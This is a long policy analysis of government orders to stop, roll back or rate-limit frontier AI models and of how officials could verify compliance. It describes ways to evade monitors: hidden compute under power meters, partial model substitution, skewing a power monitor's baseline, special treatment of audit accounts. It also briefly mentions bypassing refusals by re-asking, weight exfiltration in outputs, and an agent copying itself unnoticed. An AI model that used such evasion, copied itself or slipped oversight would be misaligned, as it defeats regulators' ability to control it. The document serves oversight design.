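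Customised models are harder to roll back. Many customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. That training changes one version's weights, and the changes don't simply carry over to an earlier version. The customer has to repeat the training on the old model, if the data still exists. An order should cover customised copies explicitly, because they keep most of the abilities of the model they came from.

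A long-running agent depends on notes that it wrote earlier. Suppose an agent has 600,000 tokens of notes and is rolled back to an older model that can read only 200,000 at once. The agent's software must first shorten the notes, and if the shortened version omits a payment the agent already made, the agent may pay again.

The old model may also be easier to misuse. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 4.7 than against Fable 5. Rolling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.7 would remove access to the more advanced exploits but make the simple ones easier to obtain. The company could not just attach Fable 5's filter to the older model, because the filter's first stage reads the internal activity of one specific model. Engineers would have to refit the filter to Opus 4.7 and repeat the tests.

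A company may also lack the computing power to serve everyone with an old model. If the example service's earlier model generated only 3,000 tokens a second per server, all 1,250 servers together would produce 3.75 million, and the company would have to refuse about 6% of requests at the peak. When OpenAI restored its older models, it offered GPT-4.5 only on the Pro plan. Willison quotes Altman's explanation that "it costs a lot of GPUs". A company could shorten a rollback by keeping some servers running the old version permanently, but it would have to pay for them even if no order came.

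### How business customers prepare

Some companies already ask AI suppliers for contract terms that let them stop a system themselves. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Monique Bhargava says that customers no longer have the hardware on site, and that large ones do not always know when a supplier has switched on an AI feature. She advises customers to decide in advance when to slow a system and when to stop it. Contracts should also settle who is liable if a customised model causes harm, because it is hard to separate the effect of the supplier's model from that of the customer's data.

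A stop clause protects a customer from a runaway agent, but it doesn't keep the work going after a government stops the agent. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, urges organisations to plan for that case too, and notes that members of Congress introduced two more bills in September, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of their AI users. A customer with records of those checks might keep its access under another order like the one in June, if the developer had time to accept the records as proof.

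A customer's most useful preparation is probably a second model from another supplier. It has to be set up before the order arrives, with its own instructions and access keys, and the customer should regularly test it on a sample of real tasks. If the government restricted several American companies at once, switching to another American supplier would not help, but an open-weight model on the customer's own machines would. No supplier can change or withdraw that model, though the customer has to pay for the machines and maintain them.

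The June suspension was a mild test of all this. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog's study of the episode, Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Forrester judged that few businesses had built it deeply into their systems. Losing a model that companies had relied on for a year would be much worse.

### What an order to one company leaves running

Cloud partners run their own copies, and AWS's customers lost Fable 5 only because AWS agreed to act. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back slightly later than Anthropic's own customers. These partners have to do more for a rollback than for a stop, because each needs a copy of the earlier version and enough suitable chips, and has to test that version. An order could name every host, or the law could require developers to sign cloud contracts that oblige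 hosts to comply.

Cancelling a release or cutting off customers would not in itself stop a developer's own staff from using a model, or stop an agent working inside the company. Lutnick's letter barred foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but apparently let American employees continue. Such internal use is a minor concern if officials fear that criminals will misuse a model. It is more worrying if they fear what the model does by itself, because agents inside the company may have access to its code and chips. IANS relays reports that OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites in ways the company did not intend, though the reports do not tie those cases to GPT-6.1 Astra.

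An order to end all inference would stop the company's own staff from running the model, but it would also prevent engineers from finding the fault. The order could make an exception for supervised tests on machines with no outside connection.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to control access, fix safeguards in every copy or withdraw the model. A government could order download sites to remove the files, which would inconvenience new users but not affect existing copies. Refusals trained into the weights are a weak barrier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

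Open models are also cheap to run. A 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, though it didn't get as far.

### Where users went in June 2026

When a service is halted, its users can switch to a rival the same evening. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic cut off Fable 5, and that businesses around the world are reassessing their dependence on American technology. The timing was partly luck, since a launch takes much longer than a day to prepare.

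*Quantitative Analysis* tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. The table gives five vendors' shares of the tokens users sent to models there.

| Week in June | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released, then stopped) | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
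| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

The blog's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens a week to 5.63 trillion. If it had kept its 20.7% share of the growing market, it would have had about 6.6 trillion in the last week, roughly 1 trillion more than it did. GLM had more than 2 trillion, so over half of its traffic must have come from somewhere else. GLM's starting point of zero is also misleading, because the blog's daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total.

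Developers had already been moving to Chinese models for months. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that Chinese open-source laboratories account for more than half of OpenRouter's usage, up from about 2% in mid-2025. OpenRouter's users switch models easily, so they are a poor guide to how large companies with direct contracts behave. The order probably sped up the shift, but most of Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter stayed with its other models.

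The substitution was awkward for a policy meant to keep hacking skills away from foreign intelligence services. Anyone in the world could download GLM-5.2, and *Quantitative Analysis* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which it detected software flaws better than Anthropic's Claude Code did.

### How far the open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by counting the days back from each open model to the first public closed model with the same score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. The gap grows until a better open model appears, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

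Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026 on its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. AISI tested hacking skills in July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

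| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public test questions | 4 to 6 months |
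| *How far behind are open models?* | Private test questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private questions matters because developers can train on public ones, even by accident. The estimate of three or four months may therefore somewhat understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag even longer.

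The gap may be narrowing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of task an open model can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection is very uncertain, because open models have nearly caught up before. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o on a combined score by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, but closed models then pulled ahead again.

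### Futile, or a few months gained

One reading of this gap is that an order to a single company harms the company and does almost nothing for the public. Its customers move to a rival within hours and to an open model, which has no classifier or off switch, within months. Some dangerous capabilities are already available in open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates.

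The other reading is that even a few months are useful. AISI calls the gap "preparation time". During it, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A hospital network that fixes its systems in those months is safer even though the open model is still released.

The value of delaying a closed model depends largely on how open developers make progress. Suppose open models trail by four months and an order delays a closed model by three. If open developers learn mainly from closed models, for example by training on their answers, the open version also comes three months later and everyone gains that time. If they advance independently, the open version comes on its original date, and the closed model will have been public for only one month instead of four. Defenders then benefit from the delay only if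 they can use the closed model while the public cannot. The list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 gave some defenders that access, so a restricted release makes more sense than a full stop under either assumption. Open developers probably do some of both, and nobody has measured the mix well.

The effect of an order to one company also depends on the kind of danger. Such an order is weakest against a skill that rivals also offer, which is what Anthropic argued about the Amazon technique. It is stronger against a skill that only one model has. Kimi K3.1 Pro took five months to match Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks, so a stop in June could have withheld that level of hacking ability from the public for about that long, unless a closed rival reached it sooner. An order can work completely against a fault in one company's model, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because users who switch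 to a rival no longer encounter the fault.

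## Verifying that a company complied

Officials have to decide whether to believe a company that says it has obeyed an order. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers could see that Fable 5 was no longer available to them, but they could not have seen whether a copy was still running for the company's own staff. A report of compliance can contain up to four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence from outside | Evidence from inside | Main gap |
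|---|---|---|---|
| The forbidden model no longer answers | Test accounts, tests of which model wrote an answer | Logs, recomputed samples of answers | Customers whom a tester cannot imitate |
| Volume stays below the cap | Refusal rates, which are a weak guide | Token counts from complete logs, network meters | Answers left out of the count |
| The filter blocks the capability | New attacks by outside testers | Records of which filter is running | Techniques nobody has tried |
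| No hidden copy runs | Almost none | Meters, chip attestation, inspections, employees | Machines nobody knows about |

### Test accounts and speed measurements

The simplest check is to call the model by name and see whether it responds, as Willison did about once a minute on the night of the June order. If the service is supposed to have stopped completely, a single response shows that something is wrong. Officials would want several kinds of account, including a free one, a business one and one at each cloud reseller. They should open these accounts before the order, because a new account that only calls a banned model is easy to spot.

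An offer to sell a stopped model is weak evidence that the developer is still running it, because the seller may be supplying a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not sell. Of the 24 model offers they tested, 11 failed an identity test, and another 3 produced answers noticeably unlike the official model's. Two services that advertised GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. If a website still advertises a banned model a week after a stop, officials should test what it is selling before they accuse the developer.

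Outsiders can check a cap on volume only indirectly. Suppose the example service refuses 37.5% of requests at the peak. With 1,000 requests, a tester could measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points. But the rate would be the same whether the company was serving 2.5 million of the 4 million tokens a second that users wanted or 5 million of 8 million, and only the company knows the demand. Response speed is also a poor measure, since it can change while total output stays the same. A sudden change in speed might suggest that the company has switched models or chips, so a tester could at least use it to decide when to look more closely.

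Officials who hire outsiders to attack a filter also need to keep those attackers' accounts secret, because a company could apply a stricter filter to accounts it recognises as the government's. Officials could check for this by running the same attacks from secret accounts and from accounts the company knows are the government's. A large difference in the results would suggest that the company was filtering them differently.

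### Which model wrote the answer?

A rollback is harder to verify than a full stop because the service keeps running. The company could claim to serve last month's model while still using the newer one for some requests. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse fraud, in which a provider charges for a good model and substitutes a cheaper one, but their tests should detect either substitution.

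*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several simple methods. Asking a model its name is unreliable, because the operator can instruct it to give a different one. Published test questions can separate a strong model from a weak one, but an operator can recognise them and send only those to the model it claims to be running. In earlier research, a classifier of writing style told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one family about 80% of the time. In Cai and colleagues' tests, such classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. That failure might not matter to a regulator, because an order forbidding a model would also forbid compressed copies of it.

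Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured the error rates of two more elaborate tests on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. The first, LLMmap, sends carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. The second, model equality testing, compares a batch of answers with a batch from the official model and estimates whether both could have the same source. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services in 3% of trials and missed dishonest ones in 5%. Model equality testing wrongly flagged honest services at a similar rate but missed dishonest ones in almost a fifth of trials. The dishonest services in these trials answered every request with the wrong model.

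A company that wanted to cheat would more likely send only some requests to the forbidden model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for such partial substitution. The tester needs a copy of the claimed model's weights and uses it to score each answer:

z = Σ(s − H) / √V

Here s is the surprisal of a token, which is higher the less likely the claimed model was to write it. H is the expected surprisal at that point, and V is the expected variance summed over the whole answer. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero, while one from another model may score much higher. The tester counts how many answers in a batch of 200 score above 3.

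Honest providers run the same model with different settings, and this can look like cheating. API-TAIL therefore adjusts for the batch's temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, and then sets the alarm level high enough to tolerate a range of ordinary settings. Other methods detect less when given this tolerance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that ranks the API's answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. When Mei and colleagues calibrated it to accept the same range of settings, it never detected a 10% substitution in 200 short answers.

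API-TAIL did much better, except against the previous release of the same model, which was the hardest substitute to detect. A regulator checking a rollback would have to tell a model from its previous release. When the previous release wrote a tenth of the answers, API-TAIL detected it in 33% or 42% of trials with short answers, depending on the host. With longer answers, it detected one host's copy in 69% of trials and the other's in almost none. The tests covered two open model families of modest size, and a bigger jump in ability between releases would probably be easier to detect.

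*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that does not need the model's weights. IRIS prompts the model for random numbers or strings. Models deviate from randomness in different ways, so a classifier can identify them by features such as how often each digit appears. IRIS also estimates what share of the traffic goes to another model.

| Test | What the tester needs | Honest services flagged | Cheating detected |
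|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, tested by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | A library of known models' answers | 3% | 95%, when every answer comes from the wrong model |
| Model equality testing, tested by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Answers from the official model | 4.7% | 81%, when every answer comes from the wrong model |
| API-TAIL, by Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's weights and 200 answers | At most 6.9% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, when a tenth of answers are wrong |
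| IRIS, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Sample answers from the claimed model and 80 requests | 1.7% | 85% on average, when 30% of answers are wrong |

The IRIS figure leaves out 54 of 272 model pairs that were too hard to separate, many of them close relatives. IRIS also detected differences between 14 of 15 pairs of providers running the same open model, because their software and number formats differed. In Mei's tests, a provider that openly added its own system prompt triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A company under an order may well add new instructions to its model, so the government should question the company about a positive result before fining it.

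All of these tests need sample answers for comparison, and nobody outside the company can collect them from a model once it is off. Officials considering a rollback should gather a few thousand of the newer model's answers before issuing the order.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a share f of traffic still reaches the forbidden model and a tester sends n random requests, or probes. The chance that at least one reaches the forbidden model is

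1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share still reaching the forbidden model | Probes for a 95% chance of finding it | Forbidden answers a day in the example service |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32.4 million |
| 1% | About 300 | 3.24 million |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 324,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 32,400 |

If 300 probes find no forbidden answers, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of answers are forbidden, which still allows more than 3 million a day. Sending 30,000 probes would take only four hours at 125 answers a minute, the output limit for 800-token answers from Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's Start tier.

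This sum assumes a perfect test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a version for imperfect ones:

n = ln(1/δ) / (f × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the forbidden model, and q is the chance that the test recognises an answer from that model. If the test recognises only half of the model's answers, the tester needs twice as many probes.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and 0.01% of answers are substituted, 30,000 probes produce about 300 false alarms and three genuine finds, with nothing to distinguish them. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require a test that wrongly flags at most one honest answer in 600,000. The published tests judge batches of answers and fall far short of that standard on single ones. Outside sampling is therefore good at finding a substitution of 10% or more and poor at finding one of 0.01%.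 IRIS needed roughly 64 requests to detect a 5% share and 8 to detect a 40% share between commercial models that differ clearly.

The calculation also assumes that the company cannot recognise the probes. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could cheat less when requests look like an audit. API-TAIL asks questions drawn from ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which blend in fairly well, but repeated requests for random digits are easier to spot.

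Probes sent from test accounts, however many and however well disguised, cannot detect a forbidden model that serves only one favoured customer or the company's own engineers. Officials could ask large customers to forward a sample of the answers they receive, but a customer who benefits from the cheating would have no reason to cooperate.

### Records the company cannot rewrite

Checks from inside begin with a log of what the service did. So that the regulator can detect later edits, the software can calculate a hash of each record, a short string that changes completely if a single letter changes. Each new record includes the previous record's hash, and the company sends the hashes to the regulator as the software produces them. If the company later changes or deletes a record, the log no longer matches the regulator's hashes.

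Such a log proves that nobody changed the records afterwards, but it may have been incomplete from the start. A company that ran a hidden copy of the service could leave that copy out of the log.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to close that gap with devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The system would work in four steps:

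1. The device rewrites the parts of each message in which someone could hide information, such as spare header fields and the exact timing.
2. It calculates a hash of the content and sends the regulator only the hash.
3. The company stores the content itself.
4. The regulator later picks hashes at random. The company must send the matching content to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the regulator.

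A passive optical splitter would also give the company a copy of everything sent to the regulator, so it could confirm that only hashes had left. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to outside probes, but here the company cannot treat the sample differently, because it commits to every record before it learns which ones the regulator will choose.

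Nobody has built a demonstration device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. The storage looks manageable. Services that stream answers typically add about 200 bytes of overhead to each token, so the example service would have to store about 52 terabytes a day, enough to fill two or three large hard disks.

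The same devices could help check a cap on volume. At 2.5 million tokens a second, the example service would send about 500 megabytes a second. But an operator could put several tokens into each message and send fewer bytes per token, so counting tokens in a random sample of records would be more reliable.

The design depends on guards or cameras to confirm that there are no other cables. It also monitors only what leaves the building, so it would not directly reveal a hidden model whose results stayed inside. This matters less if the company is secretly serving customers, because their answers have to leave the building.

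### Recomputing a sample of answers

A regulator with a complete log still has to check that the model named in it wrote the answers. The regulator can run the model again on the same question, but the new answer often differs from the logged one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers sent the same question to a model 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

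Their method, Token-DiFR, needs the random seed, the number from which the software derives its "random" choices. The auditor feeds the question and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each point with that seed. When the company is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match. The auditor scores the rest by

d = (ℓₐ + T × gₐ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

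where ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, T is the temperature and g is the random number derived from the seed. The subscript a stands for the auditor's token and c for the company's. Rounding errors usually produce small values of d, while a different model produces many large ones. Token-DiFR could tell a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, less than half of one average answer in the example service.

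The check requires very little computation. One of the example service's 1,250 servers could check 3,200 answers of 800 tokens in less than 11 minutes, even at the speed it generates text. In practice it would be faster, because an auditor's chips can process a whole finished answer at once. The main difficulty is that the auditor needs the weights, the exact settings and the seeds.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses a similar check to detect a different offence, the theft of model weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. It warns that each token that fails to match could carry hidden data, up to about 17 bits for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An auditor should therefore investigate even a small share of mismatches.

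In theory, a company could avoid sharing anything by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 30 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving one 800-token answer would take about 17 days.

Recomputation shows nothing about answers missing from the log, so it works best together with taps on the cables.

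### Power meters and hidden copies

A power meter is most useful for confirming that machines are off. If the example company says it has switched off 625 servers, the site's power draw should fall from 12.5 megawatts to 6.25. A meter is nearly useless for verifying a cap on tokens unless the operator switches off idle servers.

Hidden work on machines that are supposed to be running is a harder problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, which the operator controls. A cheat could do the declared work efficiently, let the auditor assume that it was inefficient, and spend the saved energy on hidden work. The energy limit on the hidden share of capacity is

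h × (r₁ − r₂) / r₃ + E / (r₃ × C)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest plausible values for the energy used by a declared operation are r₁ and r₂, and r₃ is the lowest value for a hidden operation. E is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything else, such as idle chips and cooling, and C is the machine's capacity over the period.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With both limits applied to measurements on A100 chips, hidden work could in the worst case reach 116% of declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because it can use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. If the auditor could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%. For the example service, 5.9% of capacity would be very roughly 32 million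 answers a day, so even the best case leaves room for a substantial hidden service.

Other researchers look at the pattern of the power draw instead of the total. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in telling whether a single H200 chip was training a model, running one or doing other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that uses recordings of only the permitted work and raises an alarm at anything different. On the test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

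However, Kimpson also found ways to stop the monitor from detecting training without setting off an alarm. The alarm level was based on about 28 minutes of recordings, and adding 90 seconds of training to them reduced detection of the best-hidden training to zero. An auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings. Occasionally running forbidden work on purpose to test the monitor also helps, provided the work resembles the cheating the auditor is worried about, because the compromised monitor still caught more obvious training.

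Kimpson used one chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights. Both pattern studies looked for hidden training, which is a more serious limitation for an order against a running service. A hidden copy that answers users does the same kind of work as the permitted model, and neither study tested whether power draw would distinguish the two.

### Attestation by the chip

Some recent chips can produce evidence about their own software. Inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, the chip's security system calculates a hash of the software and weights and signs it with a secret key. An auditor can check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved versions.

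Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one H100 chip running a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at once, the chip produced about 3% fewer tokens a second and took 16% longer to return the first token. With a single request it lost 15% of its speed, but a commercial service rarely runs one request at a time. For the example service, a 3% loss would be about 150,000 tokens a second, which it could easily spare.

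An order that relied on attestation should list the permitted models. A company could easily get around a list of forbidden ones by changing a single weight, which gives the model a new hash.

Attestation requires the government to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company. It covers only the chips that take part, so a hidden copy could run on others. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method sufficient to verify a chip against a highly capable attacker, such as a state that interferes with the chip's manufacture. That standard is probably too strict for a domestic order, where the government mainly distrusts the company.

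### Inspectors and employees

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Undeclared work could run in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Taps and attestation can help with known sites, but finding hidden ones requires purchase records, electricity bills and people.

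An inspector can count servers, compare serial numbers with purchase records, trace cables and seal machines that should stay off. These checks cover hardware, which is slow to change. A visit is weak evidence about which model is running, because the company can change the software minutes after the inspector leaves, unless the inspector installs a meter or a network tap.

Employees can report things that no meter would detect, such as an instruction to keep a banned model running for one customer. Secretly serving a very large model would normally involve several engineers, any of whom could report it. Whistleblowers would need a secure way to reach officials and protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. But whistleblowing can't help if only one or two people know, or if an AI agent has copied itself to another server without anyone noticing.

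Much of the research on verification is about treaties between rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), for example, assumes a well-resourced state that can run any software it likes to disguise its activity. A national regulator dealing with a company in its own country has an easier job because it can question staff under oath, enter buildings and ask a court to punish lies. Moderately good technical evidence may be enough when anyone who falsifies it risks prison.

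### Secrecy and privacy

A company has good reasons not to give an inspector its weights or logs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the logs contain users' medical questions, legal problems and business plans. A verification system that leaked the weights or logs could do more harm than the violation it was meant to detect.

Sending the regulator only hashes protects most of this information, but short texts need random characters added before hashing, because otherwise someone could hash a list of likely messages and look for a match. For recomputation, the company could keep the weights in a secure facility that returns only a pass or fail. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system for private models, in which customers recompute recorded pieces of work inside a trusted execution environment and compare the results with the provider's hashes.

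Random sampling also limits the intrusion. If an auditor checked 3,200 of the example service's answers every day, each answer would have about a one in 100,000 chance of being checked. Storing all the others in case the auditor asks for them is a greater threat to privacy. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no records, and a large archive of conversations would attract thieves and perhaps other government agencies.

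A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records only while an order is in force, delete them after a week or two unless the auditor has selected them, and forbid their use for any other purpose. The auditor could not then investigate old violations, but this seems acceptable because an order against a running service mainly concerns what the model is doing now.

### Which tools are ready

The readiness estimates in the table are judgements based on the state of the prototypes, and a government willing to spend more could shorten some of the development times.

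| Tool | Readiness in December 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Ready | Internal use and favoured customers |
| Model-identity tests | Ready for clearly different models, unreliable for successive releases | Small shares of traffic |
| Hashed company logs | Weeks to months for a willing company | Anything the company never logged |
| Recomputation | Software exists, but the auditor needs weights and seeds | Answers missing from the log |
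| Chip attestation | Available on recent NVIDIA chips, if the company sets it up | Other chips |
| Taps on all cables | Months for a demonstration, probably years for large sites | Work whose results stay inside, untapped connections |
| Power patterns | One-chip prototypes, probably years away | A hidden copy doing the same kind of work |
| Inspection | Ready | Changes after the visit |
| Whistleblowers | Ready where the law protects them | Secrets that very few people know |

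### "Audit, telemetry, on-site inspection"

The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to verify compliance by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The Secretary could also subpoena documents and testimony. The wording is broad enough to allow every tool in the table.

Officials should be able to verify that a public service has stopped completely by sending requests to the model from test accounts at the developer and every reseller, reading records of server activity, and visiting one or two sites.

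For a rate limit, the evidence would come mostly from telemetry that the company itself produces. The bill would make the company preserve these records after an order but does not specify which ones it must create beforehand. The Secretary's rule could fill this gap by requiring hashed logs as part of the ability to shut down. For a blocked capability, an "audit" would have to include attacks by outside testers, because reviewing documents cannot show whether a filter works.

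The list is least useful for finding a hidden copy of the model. Inspectors can find only what is in the building they visit, and the bill does not protect employees who report a violation. The duty to verify begins when the company confirms that it has obeyed, and the bill does not mention any later check. A company could therefore restart the model after passing an inspection. The Secretary could investigate again but would not have to.

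The bill would also require the company to preserve the weights, which investigators need to find out what went wrong and auditors need to recompute answers. The company would therefore always have a copy it could run. The government could reduce this risk by having the company encrypt the preserved copy and split the key with the department, so that neither could load the model alone. The company would also have to delete its other copies, and officials would again have to take its word that none were left.

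## Emergency orders to telecoms networks and electricity utilities

Governments have cut off phones, internet connections and electricity far more often than they have cut off AI services. Those orders give some idea of what happens when officials slow or stop something that millions of people rely on. In Kashmir, a long-running order slowed a telecoms service without stopping it. When electricity is cut, grid operators can tell from a single number, within seconds, whether they have cut enough. No AI order has had a similar measure.

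### The president's power over radio and wire

The US president's main emergency power over communications dates from 1934. GovInfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications* gives the text of the law, section 606, which sets different conditions for radio and wire. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, the president may close any radio station or let a government department use it. Closing a wire facility requires a state or threat of war, and the power lapses no later than six months after that state or threat ends. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the whole section as applying in "wartime" or a "national emergency", which is accurate for radio but too broad for wire.

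An AI data centre receives its requests through optical fibre, so the wire clause is the closer fit. A government lawyer could argue that the cables into the building are a wire facility and that the president may close them. Closing them would cut off every company in the building. Officials also could not use the clause to respond to ordinary crime.

The section sets no deadline, describes no method of closing a station and requires no proof of compliance. Individuals who disobey can go to prison, and a corporation can be fined up to $5,000, compared with $20 million a day under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Owners can claim compensation if the government uses or controls their equipment, but the section provides none if the president only closes their station.

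Another clause lets the president, in wartime, order carriers to give essential messages priority. Carriers that obey are not liable for giving other customers' messages lower priority. An AI company that turned away paying customers to keep hospitals running would probably want the same protection.

### Phone cuts in New York and San Francisco

After the London transport bombings of July 2005, American authorities feared similar attacks and cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecoms, attributes the shutdown to the federal government. But a news report quoted on NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, says the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey decided to cut power to the transmitters in two of the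 tunnels, and the Department of Homeland Security denied that the federal government had recommended this.

The confusion led to Standard Operating Procedure 303, or SOP 303, which the government approved in March 2006. According to NSTAC, it works roughly like this:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's deputy or a federal operations centre decides that a shutdown is needed, in one tunnel or across a whole city.
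2. A national coordinating centre asks the requester a set of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary.
3. The centre confirms to the phone companies in the area that the decision is genuine, and they cut service.
4. A similar process restores service when the danger has passed.

The third step would be useful for AI. In June 2026, people close to Anthropic and the White House disagreed about what officials had demanded by phone before the formal letter arrived. If every binding order had to come through one authenticated channel, a company would know when the deadline began, and an impostor could not shut down a model with a convincing phone call.

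The department has released only a redacted version of SOP 303. When the privacy group EPIC requested the document in 2012, the department at first replied that it could not find any records. A court ordered its release in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that decision two years later, holding that the department may withhold records whose release could endanger lives, as Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) summarises. It is sensible to keep passwords and contact details secret, but outsiders cannot judge whether officials followed the procedure without seeing the questions. A Vice article from the time of the lawsuit found no known use of SOP 303.

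In August 2011, San Francisco's BART transit agency cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a planned protest. The digital rights group CDT argues in its *Wireless Shutdown Comments* that courts have consistently found such interruptions by state and local authorities unlawful.

### Kashmir at 2G speed

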